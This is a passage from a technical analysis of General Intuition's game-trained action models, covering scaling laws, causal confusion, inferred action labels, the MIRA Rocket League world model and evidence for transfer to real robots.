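Yue and colleagues measured the effect of scale more systematically. They paid close attention to data quality, recording over 8,300 hours of experienced players in about 40 games. Then they trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of a fixed set of about 7,000 hours. For each model, the loss L on unseen recordings closely followed a power law in the number of training frames D:

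L(D) = L∞ + (Dc/D)^α

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and Dc and α are constants fitted to the results. For the largest model, L∞ was 1.111 and α was 0.2336. The loss is perplexity on the keyboard inputs, where 1 means perfect prediction and 1.111 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.90 for the right key. Some error always remains, partly because two good players may act differently in the same situation.

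The exponent α determines how quickly more data shrinks the gap between the current loss and L∞. Doubling the data removes about 15% of that gap, since 2^−0.2336 is about 0.85. Halving the gap takes about 19 times as much data. General Intuition has perhaps hundreds of times as much data as this study, so it could close well over half the gap if the same law held for its clips. But the law comes from carefully recorded play in a few dozen games, and highlights from tens of thousands of games may follow a different curve.

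A lower loss also improved actual play only modestly. In a simple racing game that the researchers built, the smallest model took 41.1 seconds per lap on average and the largest took 36.8. In a simple shooting game, the difference between models was much smaller than the variation between runs. People who compared videos of the models playing commercial games preferred the larger ones, though there were only 20 videos of each model.

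Some of the difficulty came from a software mismatch rather than from scale. The program that prepared training images and the one used during play shrank the pictures in slightly different ways. People couldn't see the difference, but it made the models play worse until the team fixed it.

### When a policy copies the wrong cue

A policy can also achieve a low loss without learning to respond to the screen. In the corridor clip, the input changes only once, so a policy that ignores the screen and repeats the previous input gets 58 of the 59 frames after the first one right. Suppose this copying policy always gives the previous input a probability of 0.98 and gives the turn only 0.01. Its average loss is about 0.098. A policy that uses the screen and gives the right input a probability of 0.90 every time has a loss of about 0.105. The copying policy has a slightly lower loss, even though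 it would usually run past the doorway.

A policy trained on recordings can learn to rely on a cue that accompanies an action but doesn't cause it, which researchers call causal confusion. The standard example is a driving policy that learns to brake when its own brake light is on. In the recordings, the light and the braking nearly always go together, because drivers keep braking for a while once they start. When the policy drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never start braking.

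Training on game recordings makes this mistake likely. In the data behind *Game-TARS*, more than 90% of actions repeated the previous one. A version of the model trained with the ordinary loss predicted 59% of all actions correctly, but only 12% of those that differed from the previous action. The developers then gave each new action full weight in the loss and halved the weight with each repetition. With these weights, the copying policy in the corridor would have an average loss of about 1.5, while the loss of the policy that watches the screen would stay at 0.105.

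The change lowered the ByteDance model's overall prediction accuracy to 47% but raised its accuracy on changes to 39%. The model also played better. Its success rate in Minecraft combat rose from 15% to 22%, with smaller gains in other tasks. Prediction accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to judge an action model, including General Intuition's.

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with an earlier version of their model in *Learning to play*. When the policy had access to its past actions, it did well on recordings but very badly in games. Hiding the past actions solved this, but the policy then couldn't adjust to different mouse sensitivities. In 2026 they restored access to the past actions. With more data and the separate network for predicting the parts of an action, causal confusion was much weaker, and the model held keys down for more natural lengths of time.

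To study why, Yue and colleagues first built a toy version of the braking problem. A small network received one signal for an obstacle, one for the brake light and three of random noise. They scored it by subtracting two log-probabilities:

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A network that brakes with probability 0.9 for the obstacle and 0.3 for the light scores about 1.1. If the probability for the light falls to 0.009, the score rises to 4.6. Networks with more layers learned more quickly to ignore the light. A network without nonlinear layers made no progress, even though a simple linear rule would have solved the problem.

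No such clean test exists for a commercial game, so the team used a substitute test on the large models. They replaced about half of the frames in a sequence with frames from other scenes in the same game, kept the record of past actions unchanged and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change means the model relies on the frames. The change generally grew with more parameters and more data, except in the smallest dataset, which had about 400 hours.

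The result favours General Intuition's strategy, because it suggests that scale reduces one of the best-known faults of behaviour cloning. But the score doesn't measure whether a model relies on the right part of the picture, so a policy that brakes when it sees a brake light on the screen could score well. The scores also kept rising after models had begun to overfit, memorising their training data and getting worse on new recordings.

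### Recorded and inferred labels

Nearly all game video online lacks labels, so the value of Medal's data depends partly on how well software can fill them in. An inverse dynamics model infers each missing action from what happened before and after it. A policy has to predict the action at time t from the frames so far, p(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), while an inverse dynamics model can use the whole clip, p(a_t | o_1, …, o_T), which makes its task much easier. In the corridor, the policy must predict whether the player will turn, while the inverse dynamics model only has to detect that the view did turn. But it can't recover inputs that had no visible effect, and it needs some recorded labels to learn from.

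Recorded labels can be wrong too. If the software logs an input slightly late, it pairs the input with a frame that already shows the result. *Game-TARS* warns that a policy trained on such pairs can degenerate into an inverse dynamics model. The policy learns to press left when the view is already turning left, so in a real game nothing prompts it to begin the turn. The paper corrects the timing by tracking the mouse cursor in the video and matching its path to the recorded movements.

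The most direct evidence on inferred labels comes from the two studies by Yue's team. In 2025, the team trained a policy on their own recordings and 16,000 hours of video with inferred labels. At first it predicted actions less well than a policy trained on recorded labels alone, but after fine-tuning on the recorded labels it predicted them better. In 2026, the team used about ten times as much inferred data as recorded data. The loss fell substantially again, but lap times in the racing game barely changed, and people who watched the model play showed no significant preference for it.

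If adding ten hours of inferred data for every recorded hour makes no visible difference to play, a recorded hour must have been far more useful in that setting. But the labels may not explain the difference. The team suspects that the online videos included too much unrelated footage, which taught the model movements that looked out of place. Neither study trained two policies on the same videos, one with recorded labels and one with inferred labels, so their results don't show how much the labels themselves matter.

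NitroGen suggests that imperfect labels can be good enough. Software labelled the videos by reading pictures of controllers, which is easier than inferring actions from movement, and got about 96% of the buttons right. At that rate, a 60-frame clip could have two or three wrong frames, even if only one frame contains a decision. The model still learned to play many different games. NitroGen also shows that a rival can assemble tens of thousands of hours of labelled gameplay without a service like Medal.

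General Intuition uses inferred labels as well. De Witte showed Latent Space the company's model predicting keyboard and mouse inputs for other people's game videos and then for real-world footage, as if somebody were steering the camera. Real-world footage has no true inputs to compare with the predictions, so the company first tested the method by moving from simple games to more realistic ones, where it could check the predictions against players' actual inputs.

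If this works well, the recorded clips are mainly useful for labelling other video, and a rival might need only a few thousand recorded hours to get started. Medal's advantage would then be its variety of games and its record of details that are hard to infer, such as small mouse movements. General Intuition could measure that advantage by hiding the labels on some of its clips, inferring them again from the video, and testing whether a policy trained on the inferred labels plays worse than one trained on the originals.

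## What is the company's world model, and what did it show?

Recordings show what players did, but not what would have happened if they had done something else. If a policy drives a car into a wall that no recorded player hit, the data contain no next frame for it to learn from. A world model can fill this gap by predicting what follows any action. The policy can then try moves that nobody recorded and learn from its failures without damaging a robot.

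General Intuition has described this use since its launch in 2025, according to GamesBeat. Most other developers of world models sell the simulated worlds themselves, according to SiliconANGLE's *Game-clip AI startup General Intuition in talks to raise $300M* (2026). But Odyssey, another world model company, also proposes training inside them. Its essay *The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience* argues that policies can train entirely inside a world model and may then cope with opponents and environments they have never encountered.

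A world model can also help a policy after it has been trained. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes how an AI system can use one to evaluate a decision before acting on it. For example, a robot could predict the results of three routes around a table and take the one that doesn't end in a collision.

### One round of practice

Suppose a policy is learning Rocket League, a game in which two teams of rocket-powered cars try to knock a large ball into each other's goal. A round of practice inside a world model could go like this:

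1. The developer gives the world model a few real frames to start from, perhaps with the ball at rest in front of the opponents' goal.
2. The policy receives the latest frame and picks an action.
3. The world model predicts the next frame. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for, say, ten seconds of play.
4. A scoring rule gives the attempt 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the policy.

A common form of this adjustment changes the policy's parameters θ by

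Δθ = η (R − b) ∇ log π(a|o)

R is the attempt's score, b is the average score and η sets the size of the step. The formula contains the same log-probability as behaviour cloning, but weights it by how well the attempt went, so actions from above-average attempts become more likely and those from below-average attempts less likely.

In the simplest case, the policy only chooses whether to drive at the ball or wait. At first it drives with probability p = 0.5. Driving leads to a goal in 30% of attempts, and waiting in 10%, because a teammate sometimes scores. The average push towards driving is p(1 − p) times the difference in scoring rates, or 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. With a step size of 10, one update raises the probability of driving to 0.62.

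This works only if the world model's predictions are right. In MIRA, the company's public world model, a ball that nobody touches for a while tends to pick up speed and roll towards a goal. Suppose it rolled into the opponents' goal so often that waiting scored 60% of the time. The push would then be 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.075, and the same update would lower the probability of driving to 0.32. The policy's success rate would rise from 45% to 50% in the world model but fall from 20% to 16% in the real game. After many more updates, the policy would nearly always wait, and would score 60% of the time in the world model and 10% in the real game.

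The rolling ball is real, though the percentages are invented. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a policy can learn to exploit such errors without anybody intending it. Developers can limit the damage by keeping imagined attempts short, testing the policy regularly in the real environment and recording new data where the world model is wrong. Odyssey's PROWL system takes the last approach, using an agent that explores games adversarially to improve a world model.

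Before they started the company, General Intuition's founders had trained agents inside two world models that simulated simple Atari games, IRIS (2023) and DIAMOND (2024). IRIS compressed each frame into a short series of tokens, while DIAMOND used diffusion to predict the frames directly. The driving model GAIA-2 (2025) generated several camera views at once. MIRA combines elements of all three by compressing frames, using diffusion and generating several views.

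### How MIRA generates a match

General Intuition released MIRA on 6 July 2026, in the same week as de Witte's forecast about robots. It built the model with Kyutai, a nonprofit AI lab in Paris, and with the cooperation of Epic Games, which owns Rocket League. Anyone can play against it in a browser. After a short opening clip, a neural network generates every frame of the demo without a game engine. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*.

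MIRA simulates matches of two against two. At each step it estimates

p(z_{t+1} | z_{≤t}, a_{≤t})

where z_t is a compressed version of all four players' views at step t, and a_t contains the keys that all four are pressing. A step lasts a tenth of a second.

The compression comes from a video codec, a pair of networks that shrink video and restore it. The first part is DINOv3, an image encoder that Meta already trained on a huge collection of pictures. The team left it unchanged and added a small layer that compresses its output further. Two video frames of 288 by 512 pixels contain 884,736 colour values, and the codec reduces them to 4,608 numbers, a factor of 192. The numbers for one step are called a latent. The second part, the decoder, turns a latent back into two frames.

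The world model is a transformer with 5 billion parameters. It predicts the next latent from earlier latents and the players' actions using flow matching, which π0.7 also uses for movements.

Most game world models receive one player's actions and have to predict what the other players will do. MIRA receives all four players' key presses in a fixed order. It combines the four players' views in one grid and predicts them together, so that information about the ball in one view can affect the other three. It receives no information about which keys affect which part of the picture, so it has to learn from the recordings that player 2's jump lifts player 2's car, and that player 3 sees this only when looking in the right direction.

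During training, the team randomly hid some players' actions, so the model had to predict from the scene alone what those players would do. As a result, it can drive any car that nobody controls. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent must contain a world model. MIRA is a modest example of the reverse, a world model that has learned a policy. That policy imitates the players in its training data, which were all copies of one bot.

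MIRA starts a match from a short clip of real play. At each step, it predicts one latent, decodes it into two frames, adds it to its memory and drops the oldest latent. The memory holds 20 latents, or two seconds of play. Each step takes about 70 milliseconds on one Nvidia B200, a high-end data-centre chip, and produces 100 milliseconds of play, which is fast enough for the demo's 20 frames per second.

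### Image quality, control and physics

Small errors could easily add up, since the model generates each new frame from earlier frames it generated itself. Hu and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real frames, with lower scores being better. The score stayed nearly flat for five minutes, the longest period they measured, although the training clips lasted only four seconds. The detailed five-minute curves come from smaller single-player versions with a billion parameters. The team also saw matches run for hours without collapsing.

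A steady FID shows that the frames still look like Rocket League. It doesn't show that the score is right or that the car went where the player steered it, and a practice environment needs both. The researchers therefore built a separate test of control. They trained a detector to tell from video which of nine keys a player was pressing. For each key, they measured the detector's average precision (AP) on generated video and on real video that had passed through the codec, then divided the two:

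ARR = AP_generated / AP_reconstructed

A score of 1 means that a key's effects are as visible in the generated match as in a real one. A single-player version with a billion parameters averaged 0.91 across the nine keys. The measure agrees well with human judgement, with a correlation of 0.84 across several models.

The model did worse than this average on rare actions. It showed a key's effects more faithfully the more often that key appeared in the training data, and it was worst at rolling in the air and reversing. A policy practising in MIRA would therefore get its least reliable feedback on the unusual manoeuvres it had the most to learn about.

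The evidence on physics is mixed. In generated matches, cars knock each other off course and the ball bounces off walls. When one car destroys another, the attacker's view shows the word "DEMOLITION", the victim's view fills with an explosion, and a third player sees smoke in the distance. The model also keeps parked cars still, although its training data contained no scene in which every car was parked, so it must have learned something about what makes a car move as well as what a match usually looks like.

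For a more exact test, the team measured how well a simple linear readout could recover the ball's position from the model's internal activity. The error was 2,130 game units for a version with 100 million parameters and 1,448 for the full model. A game unit is a centimetre, so the full model's error was more than 14 metres on a pitch about 100 metres long. If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere, always guessing the middle would be off by about 35 metres. The readout therefore recovers some information about the ball's position, but not nearly enough to plan a shot. The model may hold more precise information in a form that a linear readout can't extract, and its pictures suggest that it does.

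### Which design choices mattered

Hu and colleagues compared their design with alternatives by training single-player models with a billion parameters. The table gives the FID after four seconds of generated play.

| Design | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| MIRA's design | 10.7 |
| Random compression of the pretrained encoder's output | 11.9 |
| New encoder, trained to match the pretrained one | 15.7 |
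| New encoder, trained from scratch | 22.5 |
| Training on clean past frames only | 32.5 |
| No codec, predicting pixels (better of two versions) | 81.0 |
| No codec, predicting pixels (simple version) | 104.9 |

Predicting pixels directly, as DIAMOND did, worked by far the worst. The picture turned into warped texture within a second, and the two pixel models responded to the player's key presses much less reliably, with ARR scores of 0.61 and 0.49.

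More surprisingly, the encoder trained from scratch on Rocket League reproduced real frames more accurately than the pretrained one, yet the world model built on it was worse and drifted 1.7 times as much over five minutes. The researchers attribute this to smoothness, meaning that the pretrained encoder gives similar scenes similar latents, so a slightly wrong prediction still corresponds to a plausible scene. With the other encoder, a slightly wrong prediction may not correspond to any scene. This supports one part of General Intuition's argument, because broad pretraining on ordinary images helped with a specific game more than specialised training did. But the result concerns recognising what is in a picture, which is very different from knowing how to act.

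The fifth row of the table involves the same problem as behaviour cloning. Earlier diffusion world models, including DIAMOND, learned to predict the next frame from perfect recordings. In use, they had to predict from their own flawed frames, which were not part of their training. MIRA's developers use diffusion forcing, which adds a different random amount of noise to every frame of a training clip, so the model learns to work from imperfect frames. Over a five-minute match, the FID of a model trained on clean frames was about ten times higher than that of the model trained with diffusion forcing. Diffusion forcing also trains on all frames of a clip at once, while the older method trains on only one, so the additional training signal may explain part of the gap.

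With a limited computing budget, a four-player model trained from scratch collapsed. Training first on single views and then on all four mostly solved the problem. When the team doubled the budget, training from scratch worked nearly as well as the mix of single-view and four-view training, with an FID of 9.9 against 9.4 (lower is better).

### More parameters and more data

The team trained four-player models of five sizes on the same data. Larger models produced better video, with the biggest gains between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. But the models with 2.5 billion and 5 billion parameters were about equally good, which suggests that an even larger model would gain little without more data or a different kind.

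To measure the effect of data, the researchers trained a single-player model for a fixed number of steps on different amounts of play. With less than about 50 hours, both image quality and control collapsed. Above that, more data barely improved the images, but control kept improving up to roughly 2,000 hours, the most they tested. Within a single training run, the model also learned to draw convincing frames before it learned to make them depend on the player's actions.

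Impressive video is therefore weak evidence that a world model is good enough for practice. This applies to MIRA's demo, and even more to the many world models that developers show only in short clips. General Intuition thus has a reason to want a lot of data even for a model whose video already looks good.

Outsiders have started to test the method. The startup Alakazam trained its own billion-parameter version on the public data. Its *Model Card for MIRA Mini PSD* reports that a faster variant remained stable for ten minutes, though its quality was slightly lower than the slower original's. Control over rare actions again deteriorated first. Alakazam describes the results as "plausible continuations rather than exact physics".

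### What still goes wrong

In about 40 minutes of human play with MIRA, Hu and colleagues counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that the player hadn't asked for. That is about one every 20 seconds, or one in several hundred frames. The team calls MIRA's failures rare, which is probably true for somebody trying the demo.

For a policy in training, these errors matter more than blurry pictures would. The bots behind the training data open nearly every match by boosting towards the ball, so MIRA often adds this boost even when the player doesn't. If a policy waited at kickoff, its car might still race forward and perhaps score. Training would then reward the policy for waiting, although the goal came from the boost. The fault here is that the world model sometimes disregards the player's input, unlike the causal confusion described earlier, which led a policy to act without using the screen.

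The short memory causes other errors. In one five-second stretch, the match clock read 4:54, 4:53, 4:53, 4:54 and 4:53. The replays MIRA generates after goals never match the goal just scored, and they can get stuck because replays last longer than the model's memory. In single-player versions, a car that stays out of view for more than about two seconds may vanish. The four-player model largely avoids this because another player can usually still see the car. A robot working alone has no second view, so its world model would need a longer memory to keep track of a person who walks behind a shelf.

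Some of the errors might be easy to reduce. A ball at rest starts rolling because the ball almost never lies still in the training data. The team had recorded about 2,450 hours of matches in which at least one car was idle or driven by random key presses for part of the time, but left them out of training. Including them might have taught the model more about balls at rest and players who hold back.

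### Bots, one game and no trained policy

All of MIRA's training data came from Nexto, the strongest publicly available Rocket League bot. Four copies played each match while software recorded their views, key presses and the game's exact physical state. The team used 120 virtual machines to collect about 12,500 hours of matches in 26 days, and trained MIRA on the 10,000 hours without idle or random play. Part of this collection is public as Kyutai's *Rocket Science*, a dataset for non-commercial use that contained about 2,000 hours in late July 2026. According to its description, the dataset includes no data from human players.

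MIRA therefore doesn't test whether Medal's clips are as valuable as General Intuition believes. The technical report uses the clips only for comparison. In about 5,000 hours of them, people press keys more slowly and far less regularly than the bots, which stay close to 390 actions a minute. The researchers say the demo still responds well under human control.

If anything, the result shows that a company can build a good world model of a game without Medal, as long as a strong bot exists and the game's owner agrees. Few games meet those conditions, and no robot task in an office does. The failures also suggest where human recordings could help, since MIRA is weakest when players hesitate, stop, make odd choices or try different openings, as people do. But ordinary Medal clips show only one player's view, so they couldn't simply replace the bot matches in a model that needs four synchronised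 views. MIRA also takes only key presses, while de Witte's main argument for Medal's data concerns the mouse. An outside developer's small adaptation for the shooting game Counter-Strike 2, *CS2 Latent World Model (MIRA-style)*, adds mouse movement.

The report on MIRA also includes no policy trained inside the model. The hope is that MIRA is a step towards world models "faithful enough to train and evaluate interacting agents", so the report presents such training as future work. Rocket League has little need for it. Nexto learned by playing against copies of itself in the game, where the physics are exact. An hour of practice in MIRA takes about 42 minutes on one of the most expensive chips available, and the physics are approximate. The game is useful for research because its engine provides the correct outcomes to compare with the model's predictions. Learned practice environments would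 be more useful in places that have no engine, such as a cluttered warehouse, but checking the predictions there is also much harder.

MIRA also doesn't show that anything it learned would carry over to a robot, or even to a second game. It covers one game with three arenas, nine keys and almost no randomness once all the players' actions are known. Its physics are specific to that game. Objects fall at 6.5 metres per second squared, about two-thirds of the rate on Earth, so a policy that learned to time its jumps in MIRA would mistime them in the real world.

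## Does skill learned in games carry over to real robots?

A model trained only on games has not been trained on the delays of real motors or the way a robot slips on a wet floor. General Intuition's main public evidence that such a model's skills are still useful on a physical machine is the four-legged robot in its office.

### The eight-minute test

After fine-tuning on eight minutes of real-world data, the model steered the robot using only a front camera. According to Silicon Canals, people walked through the office during the test and somebody put new objects in the robot's way. i-SCOOP adds that the robot had no destination. It explored by default and sometimes clipped a chair leg or a bin. The same base model was also running on a monitor across the room, where it had been playing a game like Fortnite for 100 hours.

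The eight minutes of data came from the street, according to i-SCOOP, so the model could not have memorised where the desks were in the office where it was tested. The test was zero-shot only for the location, because the training data included recordings from the robot.

At an assumed 20 frames per second, eight minutes is 9,600 frames, most of them almost identical to the frame before. If the robot faced a real choice every two seconds, the recording contains about 240 choices. That is very little data for learning what chairs look like from every angle, or that a person walking left will soon be further left. The model probably learned such things before fine-tuning, and the games are the obvious source. They may not be the only one, since MIRA uses an image encoder that Meta trained on ordinary pictures, and General Intuition hasn't disclosed whether its action model has a similar component.

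The short recording is weaker evidence than it seems, though. *Gait in Eight* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk in any direction after eight minutes of trial and error, using an algorithm that learns a lot from each attempt and no game data. Walking is a different problem from avoiding furniture by camera, so this doesn't refute General Intuition's explanation. But it shows that a short recording is impressive only if the same robot would learn less in that time without the games.

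General Intuition has not published that comparison. It also hasn't published how many runs the robot made, how far it walked, or how often it hit something, got stuck or needed help. De Witte told GamesBeat in June that the transfer to real robots had come "much faster" than the company expected, but he gave no figures. Takahashi's report on the September funding announcement contains no new robot results.

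Even a perfect record over a few runs would leave a lot of doubt about a robot's true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of ten successes in ten runs is p¹⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.74. Ten straight successes would therefore show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 74%. Showing with the same confidence that it is above 95% would take 59 straight successes, and 99% would take 299. Similarly, if a robot wandered for an hour without a serious collision, its true rate of serious collisions could still be as high as three an hour.

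The demonstration shows that a model trained mostly on games can get around an unfamiliar office with only minor bumps, at least for the length of a visit. It doesn't show how much the games contributed. The company already has the robot and office it would need to find out. It could fine-tune an otherwise identical model that had no game training on the same eight minutes of data, then add more robot data until the two models performed equally well. If the second model caught up after 20 minutes of data, the games would have saved 12 minutes of recording. If it needed 500 hours, de Witte's forecast would look much stronger.

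### Steering or walking?

It also matters whether the model set the positions of the robot's joints or sent steering commands to a separate walking controller. Neither i-SCOOP nor Silicon Canals specifies which it did.

Four-legged robots usually have 12 motor-driven joints, three in each leg, according to *Otto*, a paper on a simpler robot with eight. A model that controls the joints directly has to choose 12 numbers many times a second, and a few bad choices can tip the robot over. A model that only steers can send three numbers: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. A walking controller then works out how to move the legs.

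If the robot doesn't move sideways, its position (x, y) and its heading θ change over a short time Δt as follows:

x ← x + v cos θ · Δt

y ← y + v sin θ · Δt

θ ← θ + ω · Δt

A character in a first-person game moves in almost the same way. The W key sets v, and the mouse changes θ. So for a model that only steers, the robot is much like a slow game character with a low camera. Eight minutes could be enough to learn the camera's height and how far the robot turns for a given command. But ordinary games don't have keys for controlling individual joints, such as a knee.

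General Intuition's model probably steered the robot rather than controlling its individual joints. De Witte's claim covers only machines that people can control with gaming equipment, and no one uses a gamepad to move each joint of a walking robot.

Good walking controllers already exist. Margolis, Yang and colleagues trained one in simulation to follow speed commands. With it, MIT's Mini Cheetah robot ran at up to 3.9 metres per second and coped with grass, ice and gravel. The University of Leeds' *Animal-inspired AI robot learns to navigate unfamiliar terrain* describes a robot that picks its own gait and recovers from trips, even when researchers repeatedly hit its legs with a brush. A person chooses where it goes, using a joystick or a route programmed in advance.

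If General Intuition's model replaced the person with the joystick, a different system handled the balance and footwork in the demonstration. The test would then provide little evidence about whether games teach a model to control a body. Choosing a path with one camera is still a real problem, and a company that sells walking robots might pay for a solution.

The claim to work with many embodiments would also be easier to meet. Cars, drones and four-legged robots can all follow commands for speed and direction, because each machine's own software controls its wheels, rotors or legs. Part of the generality would therefore come from that software.

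### What a gamepad leaves out

A standard gamepad has two sticks with two axes each, two triggers and a dozen or so buttons. The sticks and triggers supply six continuous numbers at a time. A walking robot needs three, a typical drone needs four, and a car needs three (steering, accelerator and brake).

One robot arm with a gripper can need seven of these numbers, and two arms can need 14. Operators can still control a single arm with a gamepad by using buttons to open and close the gripper, or by switching between modes, but the work is slow.

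For a hand with 20 joints, a programmer could write a function q = f(u) that turns the six gamepad numbers u into 20 joint angles q. One trigger might close all the fingers together, which is enough to pick up a bottle. But with a fixed function, the hand can reach only a six-dimensional set of positions, however skilled the player or the model is. Buttoning a shirt requires moving the fingers independently, and the function would rule out most of those movements.

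Game recordings also lack detail about grasping. In many games, a player picks up a mug by looking at it and pressing a key, and the game attaches the mug to the character's hand. The recording shows which object the player wanted and when, but not where the fingers should go or how hard they should squeeze. Even a billion such clips would teach a model very little about how to grip an object, though they would teach it a lot about when to pick one up.

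Game video also doesn't record touch. A gripper holding an egg with one newton of force looks almost the same as one using five, until the shell cracks. A policy that takes only images as input has to output nearly the same action in both cases, and training it on more video doesn't fix this. The robot needs a force sensor, and the policy needs training data that include the sensor's readings.

Some players use steering wheels instead of gamepads. Takahashi reports that De Witte said in September that more people are playing with wheels at any moment than Waymo, the robotaxi company, has cars on the road. Skills learned from game data may carry over best to driving, since a wheel and pedals do the same job in a game as in a car. De Witte added that on any given day the company sees more accidents in simulation than happen across the United States. Real fleets record few crashes, so these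 clips could help models learn what precedes one. But players who risk nothing drive differently from people in traffic, and some crash on purpose.

The company could eventually move beyond these formats. Developers can fine-tune a pretrained model to produce new kinds of output, and members of Nerve can move up from labelling data to teleoperating robots, according to i-SCOOP. Teleoperation would supply some of the missing data, but it is the kind of slow, expensive collection that a general base model is meant to make unnecessary. Developers who start from physical data can support different robot hands more directly. Generalist, for example, says its GEN-1 model supports a broad range of them.

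### Why simulated skill can fail on a real machine

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in a virtual environment runs on a physical machine. Common causes include friction, delay, sensor noise and contact. A steering model can leave some of these problems to the walking controller, but developers still have to solve them.

A wheeled robot moving at speed v and braking as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. At 2 metres per second, that is about 25 centimetres on dry concrete with μ at 0.8, and about a metre on a wet tile floor with μ at 0.2. A policy trained only on dry concrete would brake too late on the tiles, even if it recognised every obstacle.

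A robot reacts with a delay because the camera has to capture an image, the model has to process it and the motors have to respond. If this takes 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 centimetres before it reacts. If it is turning at 90 degrees per second, it overshoots by 18 degrees. It may then correct too late in the other direction and begin to weave. Using General Intuition's API over the internet adds network delay, which varies from moment to moment.

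**Sensor noise.** Simulated sensors give exact values unless a developer adds errors, while real sensors drift. If a robot's estimate of its heading drifts by 0.1 degrees per second, it is off by 6 degrees after a minute, and a 10-metre walk ends about a metre to one side. The Robot Report describes this kind of accumulating error in tests of the Mini Cheetah. For some experiments that required precise foot placement, the researchers had to measure the robot's true position with a motion capture system. Camera images also have noise, such as glare and motion blur. Le Fil Robotique's *DAWN* (2026) describes a system that uses a world model to clean up noisy depth images. The system let the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, do parkour without retraining on the real machine.

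**Contact.** Two fingers can hold a glass only if 2μN is at least its weight, where μ is the coefficient of friction and N is the force from each finger. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons, so each finger must press with at least 3.7 newtons if μ is 0.4, or 7.4 newtons if the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2. If the force rises by 10 newtons for every millimetre the fingertip moves inwards, an error of half a millimetre changes it by 5 newtons, which is enough to drop the glass.

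A robot 40 centimetres wide has 25 centimetres to spare on each side of a 90-centimetre doorway, hundreds of times the fingertip's margin. Navigation errors are also easier to undo. A robot that brushes a bin can back up and try again, whereas dropping a glass usually ends the task. General Intuition sensibly picked the easier kind of problem for its first public robot test.

Developers can narrow the gap by varying friction, delay and noise at random during training, so that the policy doesn't rely on one set of values. They can also have the robot estimate the real values as it moves, as Margolis and colleagues did, or measure the machine before training. WATTBA's *Zelfstandige John Deere-loader leert in simulatie balanceren op twee wielen* (2026) describes a five-ton loader that balanced on two wheels, turned and drove over bumps. Its controller learned this in a simulation, using an hour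 and a half of measurements from the real machine.

Simulation is also becoming more useful for handling objects. Models trained only in ToyBlocks, a simulated table of blocks from the American research institute Ai2, carried out single actions on a real arm in 81% of trials, according to WATTBA's *Ai2 geeft open oefenwereld voor robots vrij* (2026). That is a good result for training done entirely in simulation, but a job requiring five such actions would succeed only about 35% of the time if each action succeeded independently with a probability of 0.81. Blocks are also rigid and hard to break, which makes them easier to handle than soft or fragile objects.

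These examples come from simulators that engineers built for robots. Commercial games are less realistic in some respects, because their designers choose physics that are fun. But games also offer varied scenes and human players, so a model might learn where to go from games and leave the physics to a controller trained in a robot simulator.

### A test with a comparison group

*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) includes the kind of comparison that General Intuition's demonstration lacks. The team, mostly from the company MAUM.AI, had 14 people record 335 hours of play in 31 games within a month, and trained an inverse dynamics model to label YouTube videos.

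This labelling model also uses the tenth of a second of play after the moment it is labelling. That raised the correlation between its predicted horizontal mouse movements and the real ones from 0.11 to 0.80. Its labels were still rough for games that weren't in the training data. In Battlefield 6, for example, it got 48% of key presses right and misjudged the size of mouse movements by a factor of three. A short sample of labelled play fixed most of the size error.

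The team then made three versions of InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model. The first had no game training, the second trained on 259 hours of recorded play, and the third trained on both that play and 1,055 hours of YouTube video with inferred labels. They fine-tuned and tested each version on the same robot tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | No games | Recorded play | Recorded play and inferred labels |
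|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated arm | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | 54.2 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| Meta-World, simulated arm | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| SO101, real arm | 70.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| CANVAS, simulated navigation | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |

No version of the model achieved both 96.6% on LIBERO and 83.3% on the CANVAS navigation benchmark, although the paper's abstract attributes both scores to a single model trained on more than 1,300 hours of data. The version that scored 96.6% on LIBERO had trained only on the 259 recorded hours, and it did no better at navigation than the version without games. The version that scored 83.3% on CANVAS scored 92.2% on LIBERO.

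The LIBERO result is still the best evidence in the study that game training helps with robot tasks. More than four-fifths of the improvement came from the long tasks, which require several actions in the right order. In the other categories, the version trained without games already succeeded more than 93% of the time. Game training may therefore have improved the model's ability to complete a sequence of actions more than its ability to grasp objects.

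Another possible explanation is that the version without games needed longer fine-tuning. Its loss plateaued at first, while the loss of the game-trained versions fell immediately. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of games from the effect of learning to predict any kind of action. Game training isn't the only way to reach such a score, since OpenVLA-OFT, a larger model trained on robot data, reached 97.1%.

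On Meta-World, the game-trained versions did better on the hardest tasks, where the success rate rose from 8% to 20% or more, and slightly worse on the easy ones. All three versions failed most of the time.

The only test on a real robot was small. After 208 demonstrations, the SO101 arm had to pick up a blue cube and place it in a white box. Each version made 30 attempts, so the success rates of 70% and 80% represent 21 and 24 successes. Choi and colleagues write that the result confirms transfer to real hardware, but two equally good models would often differ by three successes in 30 by chance. Reliably distinguishing a true success rate of 70% from one of 80% would take around 290 attempts per model.

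The navigation result is a little firmer. The published percentages correspond to 113 successes in 150 runs without game data and 125 with the full set. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. Most of the gain came from two outdoor scenes with misleading instructions, an orchard and a pavement, which each had five more successes out of 15.

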